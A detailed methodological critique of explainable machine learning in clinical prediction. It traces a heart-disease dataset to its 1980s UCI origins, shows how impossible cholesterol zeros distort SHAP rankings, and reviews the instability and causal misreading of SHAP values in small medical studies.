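The figures point to a different origin. In September 2021, fedesoriano, in *Heart Failure Prediction Dataset*, published a compilation of five older heart datasets on Kaggle, a site for sharing data. The five had 1,190 records between them, and removing 272 duplicates left 918. *Advanced machine learning techniques for cardiovascular disease early detection and diagnosis* gives summary statistics for a dataset with the same columns and number of patients:

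| | Huang and Huang: mean (SD) | Public compilation: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 53.51 (9.43) | 53.51 (9.43) |
| Resting blood pressure | 132.4 (18.51) | 132.39 (18.51) |
| Cholesterol | 198.8 (109.38) | 198.79 (109.38) |
| Maximum heart rate | 136.81 (25.46) | 136.81 (25.46) |

The numbers also match within each outcome group. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) used the compilation in *Explainable coronary artery disease prediction model based on AutoGluon from AutoML framework* and credited its original sources. They count 316 patients with angina among the 508 with heart disease and 55 among the 410 without, as do Huang and Huang. No document records how the data got from Kaggle to MLDataR, but two separate cohorts would not agree on so many figures by chance.

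Doctors collected the records in the 1980s in Cleveland, Long Beach, Budapest, Zurich and Basel. The original public source is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988). Huang and Huang's ethics statement refers to English data standards, a UK ethics committee and written consent from every participant, which is hard to reconcile with 1980s records from outside the UK.

The origin of the data also changes what the results mean. Huang and Huang define the outcome as heart disease diagnosed by a clinician, but in the UCI data it is a narrowing of more than 50% in a major coronary artery, seen on an angiogram (an X-ray of the arteries taken using a catheter). All the patients had this invasive test, so they are a poor guide to the general population of England today. "Angina" in these data means chest pain brought on by the exercise test, a detail that is missing from the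 MLDataR manual.

People keep losing track of where these data came from. *Heart Disease Clinical Dataset for Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Research* (Arifen, 2026), posted that June, appears to contain the same 918 patients under a new name. The teaching dataset that Padmanabhan and colleagues used, with eleven features and 1,189 patients, is probably the same compilation with the duplicates left in.

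*Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) shows that the UCI documentation has an error of its own, listing the codes for chest pain type in reverse order. With the documented labels, 72.9% of the Cleveland patients "without symptoms" have coronary disease, compared with 30.4% of those with "typical angina", the opposite of what cardiologists expect. Anyone who uses those labels to interpret a SHAP plot of this feature will read it backwards. Huang and Huang avoided the problem because MLDataR leaves the feature out.

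### A cholesterol of zero

The lowest cholesterol value in the compilation is 0, which is impossible in a living patient. An earlier version of the compilation, which still contains the duplicates, is on IEEE DataPort as the *Heart Disease Dataset (Comprehensive)*. User Jeremy Huckins warned on its page in May 2021 that missing values seemed to have become zeros, and another user counted 172 zeros for cholesterol.

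Reading 0 as "missing" is an inference. *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* (2020) reports that the UCI documentation gives −9 as the code for a missing value. But no other reading of a zero makes medical sense.

Two published tables are enough to work out how the zeros divide between patients with and without disease. Huang and Huang's means include the zeros. Wang and colleagues treated them as missing and filled them in with a mean. If they used the mean of patients with the same diagnosis, filling the gaps left each group's mean unchanged, so their means are also the means of the measured values. The calculation for patients with heart disease is:

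- The cholesterol values of all 508 patients add up to 508 × 175.94 = 89,378.
- The zeros add nothing to this total, so the number of measured values is 89,378/251.06 = 356.
- The other 508 − 356 = 152 patients have a zero.

The same steps give 20 zeros among the patients without heart disease. The two numbers add up to 172, the total the IEEE DataPort user counted, which is good evidence that the assumption is right.

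| | Heart disease | No heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 508 | 410 |
| Zeros (inferred) | 152 | 20 |
| Mean cholesterol with zeros | 175.94 | 227.12 |
| Mean cholesterol without zeros | 251.06 | 238.77 |

Without the zeros, mean cholesterol is 12 mg/dl higher in patients with heart disease than in the others, instead of 51 mg/dl lower.

The zeros probably come from two hospital groups in which coronary disease was unusually common. *Coronary Artery Disease Detection Using a Fuzzy-Boosting PSO Approach* (Ghadiri Hedeshi and Saniee Abadeh, 2014) reports that the Swiss data have the most missing values, followed by the Long Beach data. Coronary disease was present in 93.5% of the 123 Swiss patients and 74.5% of the Long Beach patients, compared with 46% in Cleveland and 37.5% in Hungary.

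If all the Swiss patients have a zero, they account for 115 of the patients with a zero who have disease and 8 of those who don't. Of the other 49 patients with a zero, 37 (76%) would have disease, which is very close to the figure for Long Beach. Anyone can check this by counting the zeros in the separate hospital files at UCI.

A cholesterol value of zero therefore gives little information about a patient's blood but a lot about which hospital treated the patient. The model can use that information to predict disease because the hospitals saw very different patients.

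### Why the ranking was stable

Suppose a classifier's only input is whether a patient's cholesterol is zero. It predicts a risk of 152/172 = 88% for patients with a zero and 356/746 = 48% for everyone else, and its average prediction is 55%. The SHAP value of cholesterol is +33 percentage points for a zero and −8 points for any other value. The mean absolute SHAP value is 12 points, enough for a substantial bar on a chart, although the classifier never uses a cholesterol measurement.

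This classifier would have an AUROC of 0.625. Among patients with a cholesterol measurement, the measured values alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.56 if they are roughly normally distributed.

Repeated splitting could not reveal the problem. A training set of 643 patients contains about 120 of the 172 zeros on average, and 95% of training sets contain between 110 and 131, so nearly every model was trained on a similar number of them. A true bootstrap would not have revealed the problem either, because it draws from the same records.

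The percentiles in the gain table imply that cholesterol ranked second in at least 85% of the runs. Its gain also had the smallest standard deviation of any feature relative to its mean, at 7.5%, compared with 8.7% for angina and 25% for fasting blood sugar. A reader who took stability as a sign of a real medical effect would have trusted cholesterol most.

It is unknown how much of cholesterol's gain comes from the zeros. Some of it must come from splits on real measurements, which may reflect disease or chance patterns in the training data. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the analysis on only the 746 patients with a cholesterol measurement. Recoding the zeros as missing would not fully settle the question, because XGBoost can also learn from which values are missing. Huang and Huang report neither analysis.

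A simpler model has the same problem. Hutson fitted a logistic regression to the MLDataR data and found that higher cholesterol was associated with lower odds of heart disease (p = 0.001). With the published coefficient of −0.00335, the model gives a patient with a recorded cholesterol of 0 odds 2.2 times those of an otherwise identical patient with 240. The coefficient is easy to read, but a doctor who believed it would conclude that high cholesterol protects the heart.

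The consequences could be worse at a new hospital. If its laboratory measured everyone's cholesterol, the model would lose the information that the zeros provided. If its software recorded a missing test as 0, the model could predict high risks for healthy people whose doctors saw no reason to order the test.

Replacing the zeros can introduce a different error. Wang and colleagues appear to have filled them in with the mean for patients with the same diagnosis, and the small standard deviations in their table support this. That would give 152 patients, all with heart disease, a value of about 251.06. Real measurements in these data are whole numbers, so if the models were trained on the filled-in values, a tree could pick out all 152 patients with two splits. This would be a data leak, and it could have contributed to their high reported AUROC of 0.956.

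The fasting blood sugar values may have a similar fault. In a version of the hospitals' data that leaves missing values blank, 138 patients have elevated blood sugar and 90 have no value. The compilation has no blanks and 214 patients with elevated blood sugar, so whoever prepared it seems to have filled about 76 of the blanks with "elevated".

### Later work

There appears to be no published correction to the February 2023 paper, though readers or the authors may have discussed the data elsewhere.

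In the companion paper, Huang and Huang proposed replacing the 10,000 runs with formulas. For accuracy and similar measures they used √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a proportion p among n patients, and they seem to have used it for gain too. But gain is a share of the improvement in a model's fit, not a share of patients, so there is no reason for the formula to apply. For resting electrocardiogram, the formula gave a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.005 over the actual runs.

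In July 2023, Huang and Huang applied part of the framework to intensive care. *Dendrogram of transparent feature importance machine learning statistics to classify associations* (Huang and Huang, 2023) uses XGBoost, gain and SHAP to study deaths among 1,176 patients with heart failure. The methods section describes one 80:20 split and does not mention resampling it. The model's AUROC was 0.662. If the split kept the proportion of deaths equal, about 32 of the 235 patients in the test set died. With so few deaths, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.055 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.77.

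The top four features by gain were bicarbonate at 6.7%, platelets at 5.2%, urine output at 5.1% and temperature at 5.0%. The last three were so close that a different split could easily have changed their order, as Huang and Huang had warned five months earlier.

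## How stable explanations are in small datasets

Researchers can judge the stability of an explanation at three levels. A global ranking is stable if the same features have the highest mean absolute SHAP values each time someone refits the model. The direction of an effect is stable if a higher value of the feature raises the predicted risk in nearly every refitted model, or lowers it in nearly every one. One patient's explanation is stable if that patient's SHAP values are similar across the refitted models.

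A feature ranking can be stable even if the individual explanations behind it are not. Suppose a model gives ST depression a SHAP value of +0.10 in half the patients and −0.10 in the rest, and a refitted model reverses the sign for every patient. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.10 in both models.

### Unstable predictions

A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction. If refitting the model changes the prediction for that patient a lot and the average only a little, the SHAP values must change too.

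Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated an outcome that affects half the population and depends on a single measurement. They drew 100 patients, added ten useless features and fitted a lasso, then repeated this 1,000 times with new patients. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%. With 5,000 patients per model, that person's predictions stayed within about 10 percentage points of the true risk. A standard formula gave a minimum sample size of 385 for this problem, which was enough to stabilise the average prediction and the calibration, but individual predictions still varied widely.

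In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used real data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted a lasso with eight features to the full dataset and to a random subset of 500 patients, then refitted each model on bootstrap resamples.

| | Full dataset | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,830 | 500 |
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
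| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Refitted predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | About 0% to 80% |
| Average difference between refitted and original predictions | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| The same, for the least stable patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |

About 7% of these patients died, so in the original small model, the SHAP values for a patient with a 20% predicted risk add up to about +13 percentage points. In the refitted models, the same patient's total could be anywhere from −7 to +73.

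The AUROC does not show this problem. Across the refitted small models, 95% of the AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.82, because the AUROC summarises all the patients and errors in individual predictions partly average out. But those errors can change decisions. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, some patients with an original prediction of 20% would have a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model.

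Tree ensembles can be even less stable. Riley and Collins used 752 of the heart attack patients, 53 of whom died, to compare a lasso with a random forest. The average difference between refitted and original predictions was 1.9 points for the lasso and 4.4 points for the forest. Setting some patients aside to recalibrate the forest raised its average difference to 6.7 points, partly because fewer patients were left to train it.

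### Similar predictions, different rankings

Explanations can also be unstable even when the predictions are stable. This happens easily when two features are correlated, because a model can get the same information from either one.

Suppose a logistic regression uses haemoglobin and haematocrit, which have a correlation of 0.95. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and their true weights are 0.3 and 0.2. Together they should add 0.5 to the log-odds of a patient who is one standard deviation above average on both. In a cohort of 200 patients, half of them with the disease, the standard error is about 0.15 for that total but about 0.48 for each weight. When one weight is estimated too high, the other is usually estimated too low, so the errors mostly cancel in the prediction.

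| Patients | Standard error of the total | Chance that haemoglobin correctly ranks first | Chance that one weight has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.15 | 54% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 63% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 0.015 | 85% | Almost 0 |

Only patients with a high value for one feature and a low value for the other can show which feature matters more, and a small cohort has very few of them. With 200 patients, the ranking is therefore little better than chance, and one of the features will often appear to lower the risk in the model. This patient's two SHAP values equal the two weights, so they are just as unreliable. Their sum is much more stable, which is a good reason to report one combined value for features that measure nearly the same thing.

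In *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) found a similar pattern in real data. They trained neural networks on bootstrap resamples from the Framingham Heart Study, using six features to predict coronary heart disease. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features by SHAP in one network but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. The dataset has 4,434 people, far more than many clinical papers use. Some of the disagreement may come from random steps in training the networks rather than from the resampling.

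### Running the same analysis again

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, examined how much explanations change when the patients stay the same and only the random seeds change. They call it "explanation multiplicity" when the same procedure gives different explanations of one case.

The researchers used four main datasets. The two small ones cover 392 women tested for diabetes, with eight features, and 988 German loan applicants, with 16. The two large ones, on American incomes and consumer credit, have about 45,000 people each. For each dataset, they trained five types of model, including random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. They first varied the training seed and kept the explanation settings fixed. Then they kept one trained model and drew new background data. Each comparison used five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations per person, or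 790 pairs for the 79 women in the diabetes test set.

Hwang and colleagues measured disagreement in three main ways:

- The distance between two sets of SHAP values, which depends on how much the values themselves change.
- The overlap between the two top-three lists. If two of the three features match, the lists share two out of four distinct features, which gives a distance of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.
- Rank-biased overlap, which compares the full rankings but gives more weight to the top.

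They set a threshold for each measure by generating random variations and calculating how much these disagreed. The distance between SHAP values almost never exceeded its threshold, but the disagreement between top-three lists often did. Small changes in SHAP values can reorder features whose values are close together.

In the two small datasets, changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the background data, though not for every model, while the background data caused more in the two large datasets. This fits the idea that small datasets allow more variation between models, but Hwang and colleagues do not claim that size is the cause, and the datasets differ in other ways.

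They trained every model for a given dataset on data from the same people, whereas a second research team would enrol new ones. In a cohort of a few hundred, new participants would probably change the explanations further, so the results for the small datasets probably understate how much two independent studies would disagree.

Even with a fixed model, new background data could change the explanation. For a neural network trained on the diabetes data, the top three features differed in 30% of pairs of runs when each run used 100 random background patients. The leading feature changed at least once for nine of the 79 women. Explanations can also be unstable with a large dataset. For the same type of network on the consumer credit data, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs, and the leading feature changed for 68% of people.

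Explanations from sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP are less stable when there are many features. Hwang and colleagues also used a dataset of 420 heart patients with 278 features, and the software selected ten of them for each explanation. The top feature changed for more than half of the test patients, and the top three differed in about 80% of pairs.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation too. One loan applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

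### Using more background patients

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much a larger background stabilizes SHAP values. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 features, using records of 44,918 intensive care admissions. They then drew 100 random sets of background patients at each of several sizes and recalculated the SHAP values with each set.

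Increasing the number of background patients from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. The variance of a simple average would fall by a factor of 10, making its typical error about three times smaller.

The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and checked how many neighbouring pairs of features appeared in the same order in another run. On their scale, where 1 means complete agreement, the average score rose from 0.43 with 100 background patients to 0.64 with 1,000. Even 0.64 is fairly low, because the formula takes a fourth root, which gives a score of 0.71 to a quarter in which only one of four neighbouring pairs matches.

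Features in the middle of the ranking were the least stable. With 1,000 background patients, the scores for the four quarters of the ranking, from top to bottom, were 0.66, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.82. Each ranking was based on SHAP values averaged over 13,476 patients, but averaging could not remove the variation because all the patients in a run shared the same background data.

In a small dataset, researchers can often avoid this by using every training patient as background. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 women in the diabetes training set, the disagreement between runs fell to about zero. Eight features form only 256 groups, so the software could also evaluate every group, which left no randomness in the calculation. But the 313 women are themselves a sample, and a different 313 would give different SHAP values.

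### Stability checks in clinical papers

In some recent clinical papers, researchers use resampling to argue that their SHAP rankings are robust. The strength of that argument depends on whether they refitted the model, how many features were candidates for the top ranks, and whether they checked the explanations for individual patients.

Coppola and colleagues had data on 206 children with pneumonia, 42 of whom received oxygen. In their 100 resamples of 165 children, they counted a feature as stable if it met three conditions:

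- It ranked in the top ten in at least 90% of resamples.
- Its mean absolute SHAP had a standard deviation below 30% of its average.
- Its effect had the same direction in at least 85% of resamples.

The five leading features, which included C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) and respiratory distress, passed easily. Each was in the top five in at least 98 of the 100 resamples. The standard deviations were 12% to 18% of the average, and the directions agreed in 94% to 99% of resamples.

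They did not report whether they refitted the model, but the standard deviations give some indication. With a fixed model and normally distributed SHAP values, as in the hospital-number example, 165 patients would give a standard deviation of only about 6% of the average. The higher figures could come from refitting the model, from skewed SHAP values, or from random sampling in Kernel SHAP, which used 100 of the 165 available patients as background.

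The number of features matters because a feature ranked at random enters the top k of p features with probability k/p. With 40 features, it would be in the top ten 25% of the time. With 11 features, it would be there 91% of the time, and so would meet the first condition by chance. The actual results were much stronger than chance, since even with only ten features, a randomly ranked one would be in the top five only half the time.

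However, k/p applies only if each resample gives a new random ranking, but bootstrap resamples all come from one cohort. If a useless feature happens to be associated with the outcome in that cohort, the association will persist in most resamples.

The condition on direction would let through three in ten useless features. Suppose the researchers refit a roughly linear model on bootstrap resamples, and the original estimate of a useless feature's weight is z standard errors from zero. The refitted weights will centre on that estimate, not on zero, so the share with the same sign as the estimate is Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share reaches the required 85% when z is 1.04. The estimate for a useless feature will be at least that far from zero, in either direction, in 30% of cohorts.

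A useless feature passes a threshold of c for agreement on direction across resamples with probability 2(1 − c), which is 12% for a threshold of 94% and 2% for 99%. Such agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although C-reactive protein is very unlikely to be useless, given what doctors know about pneumonia.

The choice of algorithm may also have helped keep the top features stable. The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio and the neutrophil percentage carry much of the same information, but both stayed in the top five. The support vector machine in this study compares patients on all their features at once, so it tends to use correlated features together. A boosting model might have relied on the ratio in some resamples and the percentage in others.

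All three conditions describe the cohort as a whole. A child's doctor would see that child's own SHAP values, which could vary much more.

By contrast, *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission* covers 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes. With that much data, the model should change little between resamples, so refitting matters less. The cleaned data had 46 variables, so a random one would be in the top ten about 22% of the time. A stable ranking is therefore informative about what the model uses, but the model is weak, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.664. The researchers also removed patient identifiers before modelling, which left no simple way to keep each patient's stays together when resampling. Their count of top-ten appearances, like the conditions in the pneumonia study, does not test individual explanations.

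The study of recovery after fractures retrained its model for each of its 50 rankings. But any two training sets within a round of cross-validation share three-quarters of their patients, so the rankings vary less than they would if the training sets had no patients in common. Chance also matters: if there were 20 features, a random one would be in the top five a quarter of the time. The design does allow a good test of individual explanations. Every patient was in the test set once in each of the ten rounds, so the researchers could compare explanations from ten different models for each patient.

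### Predicting and reducing instability

Resampling can identify the parts of an explanation that deserve the least trust, even when it cannot confirm the explanation. Flaxman and colleagues tested this with FADO, a neural network that estimates how much an outcome would change if someone intervened on each feature. They simulated datasets with known effects, ran FADO on 100 bootstrap resamples of each, and compared the spread of the estimates with their errors.

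The rank correlation between spread and error ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, depending on the type of data. Discarding the features with the widest spread steadily reduced the average error of the rest, while discarding features at random did not.

But the bootstrap intervals were much too narrow. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 39% to 82% of the time. The 39% figure came from data that could not be used to tell causes from effects. In those data, the correlation between spread and error was still 0.89, so the bootstrap identified the worst estimates well but greatly understated their error. FADO's estimates are not SHAP values, so the same correlations may not hold for SHAP.

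The method in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* calculates a range for each SHAP value without refitting the model. It adds a few imaginary patients with unknown outcomes to the leaves of a tree. If 20 of the 60 patients in a leaf have the disease, adding one patient puts the risk between 20/61 and 21/61, or 33% to 34%. If two of the six patients in a leaf have it, the range is 29% to 43%. The method finds the placement of the imaginary patients that changes each SHAP value the most and reports the resulting range.

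In one example, a decision tree classified a woman as not having diabetes. With two imaginary patients, the size of her SHAP value ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and from 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index. These ranges overlap, so either feature could rank first. Both were clearly above age, which ranged from 0.053 to 0.073, so her doctor could rely on glucose and body mass index being the top two features.

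These ranges matched the spread under a refitting bootstrap fairly well for random forests, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 across four datasets. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. The method keeps every split in place, while refitting can change the whole tree, and averaging over a forest probably reduces the effect of those changes. Some of the correlation may arise because features with large SHAP values can vary more under either method.

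Matijevic and Yau tried to make the model itself more stable. They trained 200 neural networks on bootstrap resamples, then trained a final network with a penalty for predictions that differed from those of the 200. They measured stability as the average distance between a model's predictions and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
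| Heart attack patients | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The AUROC stayed about the same. However, the penalty directly rewards predictions close to those of the bootstrap networks, so some improvement on this measure was to be expected. A stronger test would repeat the whole procedure on separate samples of patients and compare the final networks.

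It is also unclear whether the explanations became more stable. Matijevic and Yau compared the SHAP values of the penalised and ordinary networks and found rank correlations of 0.86 for the heart attack patients, 0.92 for Framingham and 0.53 for the seriously ill patients. These correlations measure how much the penalty changed the explanations, but they don't show whether the explanations would stay the same with new patients.

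Averaging the predictions of the 200 networks gave even more stable predictions. Matijevic and Yau prefer the single network because they think the ensemble is harder to interpret when its members use the features differently. But SHAP is additive, so the average of the members' SHAP values is an exact explanation of the averaged prediction, provided they all use the same background data. The disagreement among the members helps show how uncertain that explanation is, and publishing a single network hides that disagreement without resolving it.

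### Stable but wrong

Instability is a reason not to rely on an explanation's details, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. As an extreme example, a model that predicts the same risk for everyone has perfectly stable SHAP values, all of them zero.

Hwang and colleagues replaced random background samples with K-means, which summarises the data as a set of typical cases. Repeated runs then gave much more similar results. But for a decision tree on the consumer credit data, the top three features under K-means differed from those calculated with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. K-means had changed the reference group, so the runs gave consistent results for a slightly different comparison.

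Errors in the data can be just as stable, like the cholesterol values of zero in the heart disease study. The way researchers define an outcome can have a similar effect. In the pneumonia study, doctors generally followed guidelines that recommend oxygen for children with low blood oxygen or marked respiratory distress. Respiratory distress was also one of the model's features, so its high rank partly reflects those guidelines. Every bootstrap resample contains decisions made under the guidelines, so respiratory distress would probably rank high in all of them even if we learned nothing new about the disease from it.

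## Does the explanation describe the disease?

An explanation can be stable and describe the model correctly without describing the disease.

A statement such as "insulin raises the risk of kidney disease" can mean three different things:

- The model predicts a higher risk for patients who take insulin.
- Patients who take insulin have kidney disease more often.
- Insulin damages the kidneys, so some patients would avoid kidney disease if they stopped taking it.

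SHAP values explain only the model's prediction. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have diabetes, and half of those 200 take insulin. Kidney disease affects 40% of the patients with diabetes and 10% of the rest, and insulin has no effect on it. A model whose only input is whether a patient takes insulin will predict a risk of 40% for those who do and 13% for everyone else. The average prediction is 16%, so insulin use has a SHAP value of +24 percentage points for the patients who take it.

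The model predicts a higher risk for patients on insulin, and they have kidney disease more often. But if the hospital stopped everyone's insulin, the same 160 people would still have kidney disease, and some would become dangerously ill from untreated diabetes.

### A simulation with known causes

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated patients with and without kidney disease, so they knew every cause. In the simulation, smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Age also causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make hospital admission more likely. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys.

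They trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription as features, but not diabetes status. The model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated on another 100,000 simulated patients. They then calculated SHAP values with TreeSHAP, using 5,000 of the training patients as background data.

| Feature | True role | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
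| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease | Ranked first, raises the predicted risk |
| Hypertension | Direct cause | Ranked well above smoking |
| Age | Direct cause, higher age raises the risk | Higher age lowers the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Cause, through hypertension | Ranked last |

Insulin ranked first because a confounder, diabetes, was missing from the records, as in the hospital example. If the records had included diabetes, insulin would have added little to the model's predictions.

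Real risk models have the same problem. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PREDICT, a cardiovascular disease model from New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes a blood pressure drug, PREDICT gives a five-year risk of 15%. If the doctor changes only the entry for the drug to "no", the predicted risk falls to 11%. The likely reason is that people who take the drug had health problems, such as earlier hypertension, that the model does not include. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking the drug.

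Smoking ranked last because hypertension is a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. Suppose 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have hypertension, and kidney disease affects 30% of people with hypertension and 10% of people without. The risk of kidney disease is then 22% for smokers and 16% for non-smokers. But if a model already includes hypertension, adding smoking does not improve its predictions, so the SHAP value of smoking can be zero even though smoking causes some of the disease.

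Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a study of more than 17 million British adults found a lower hazard of death from COVID-19 in smokers than in non-smokers. Adjusting for mediators may have contributed to this result, because the model included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. Removing the harm that passes through a mediator would normally shrink an effect towards zero without reversing it, so something else was probably involved too. The researchers warned against a causal interpretation, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

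The reversed effect of age comes from a collider, something that two other things both cause. Here the collider is hospital admission. In this made-up population, older people have twice the risk of kidney disease:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with kidney disease | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Admitted with kidney disease | 50 | 120 |
| Admitted without kidney disease | 45 | 320 |
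| Share of admitted patients with kidney disease | 53% | 27% |

Younger people seldom go to hospital unless they have something serious, such as kidney disease, while older people go for many reasons. Among admitted patients, the younger ones are therefore more likely to have kidney disease. A model trained on these patients would correctly predict a lower risk for the older ones, but this would not mean that ageing protects the kidneys.

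A similar effect may explain the "obesity paradox", the finding that heart patients with obesity are less likely to die than other heart patients. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so patients who developed the disease without obesity may have had other, more dangerous causes, such as genetic ones, which gaining weight would not remove.

Neither more patients nor a bootstrap would have corrected any of the three results in the simulation. With 20 million patients instead of 20,000, the model would still lack the diabetes diagnoses, and everyone in the data would still have been admitted to hospital. PREDICT gave its misleading result for the blood pressure drug despite using data from more than 400,000 people.

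A readable model, such as a regression, would not have helped either. Epidemiologists call the mistake of interpreting every coefficient in a regression table as a causal effect the "Table 2 fallacy". Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation typically hold for at most one feature in a model.

The simulation was designed to show these failures, so it cannot show how common they are. While testing FADO, Flaxman and colleagues made a broader comparison using 500 simulated causal systems of each of eight types. The correlation between SHAP importance and the true effect of changing a feature ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. Each feature's plain correlation with the outcome matched the true effect as well or better, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.64. SHAP did worst in the systems with the most features. These data were also simulated, so the figures for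 a real hospital could be higher or lower.

### Risks that already include treatment

Treatment can affect a prediction even when it is not a feature. If some patients in the training data received a treatment, the model learns their risk with that treatment. The model that gave patients with asthma a low risk was correct about their risk under the care they received.

QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a milder version of this problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during the ten-year follow-up. A patient's predicted risk may therefore be low because similar people later took statins, so a low prediction does not show that the patient can safely go without them. SHAP would divide the predicted risk among the patient's features without showing how much treatment had lowered it.

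Training only on untreated patients does not solve the problem, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. In the PREDICT example, such a model would probably again give the woman a risk of about 11%, based on people who were healthier than she is. Training only on treated patients creates the opposite problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of models for ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies included only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

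### When cured meat becomes protective

Some papers interpret SHAP values as effects. In *Uncovering non-linear dietary predictors of cardiovascular disease risk in older adults*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,734 Americans with periodontitis, a chronic gum disease, and 334 of them said a doctor had diagnosed them with cardiovascular disease. The researchers trained XGBoost on the participants' diets and used SHAP to identify "strong protective factors", including meat, cured meat and added sugars. They concluded that inflammation from gum disease may partly reverse the usual risks, "rendering higher intake of meat and sugars protective", and that these patients may need their own dietary guidelines.

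It is unclear whether the paper interprets the direction of its SHAP values correctly. It treats negative values as protective, but says its plots for individual people show the probability of being free of cardiovascular disease. If all the SHAP values explain that probability, negative values mean a higher risk of disease.

The software probably counted "free of disease" as positive. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the number of people in each group, so the relative sizes of the groups can be calculated from the three figures. For all six algorithms, this calculation puts 57% to 59% of the people in the validation data in the positive group. Only 12% of the participants had cardiovascular disease, but the researchers had used SMOTE, a method that adds artificial patients to the smaller group. Four artificial patients for every real one with the disease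 would give 1,670 people with it and 2,400 without, so 59% would be free of disease. The validation data therefore also seem to have contained artificial patients, which would make the reported AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.889 unreliable.

The direction for meat is doubtful in the original data too. According to the text, people with cardiovascular disease ate significantly less meat, but their average in the table is slightly higher, 1.66 compared with 1.59.

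The direction is clearer for sugar, since people with the disease consumed 8.5% less of it. They also consumed 6.6% less energy overall, so their sugar intake relative to total energy was only about 2% lower. The survey asked about diet after the diagnosis. Doctors commonly advise heart patients to cut down on sugar and processed meat, and when patients follow that advice, both foods will look protective.

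Liu and colleagues accept that the cause may run the other way, and suggest that people who eat meat and sweets may be better at chewing. They say that the study design rules out causal inference, but still call these foods protective in their conclusion. The associations were similar in a second group of 183 patients in China, but diet and disease were also recorded at the same time in that group, so its data can't show which came first either. Only 29 of those patients had cardiovascular disease.

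The study also cannot show that gum disease reverses the effects of diet, because that would require a comparison with people who do not have gum disease, and the study excluded them.

Other papers are more careful. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 752 children with sepsis, states that SHAP values "should not be interpreted as causal or protective effects". *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on live births after fertility treatment, similarly warns that a high SHAP importance for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth.

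### Plausibility as a check

Researchers often check whether a SHAP chart is plausible, but the simulation shows that this check can accept a misleading result or reject an accurate one. A kidney specialist would probably accept insulin at the top of the chart, because diabetes causes kidney disease, but insulin was the one feature with no effect. The same specialist might object to the reversed effect of age, which correctly described the patients in that hospital.

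A plausible SHAP chart is weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose half of all models have a serious fault, and the chart looks plausible for 95% of the sound models and 80% of the faulty ones. Charts for faulty models often look plausible because most of the models' features still work normally. A plausible chart would then raise the probability that a model is sound from 50% to only 54%. An implausible chart would raise the probability of a fault from 50% to 80%, so it would be worth investigating.

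The test is even weaker if researchers can explain any result, because then no ranking could count against the model. Liu and colleagues cite the protective values for magnesium and folate as support for their model because those values agree with earlier research. They present the values for meat and sugar, which contradict earlier research, as a discovery, and suggest that iron metabolism and quick energy for an inflamed body might explain them.

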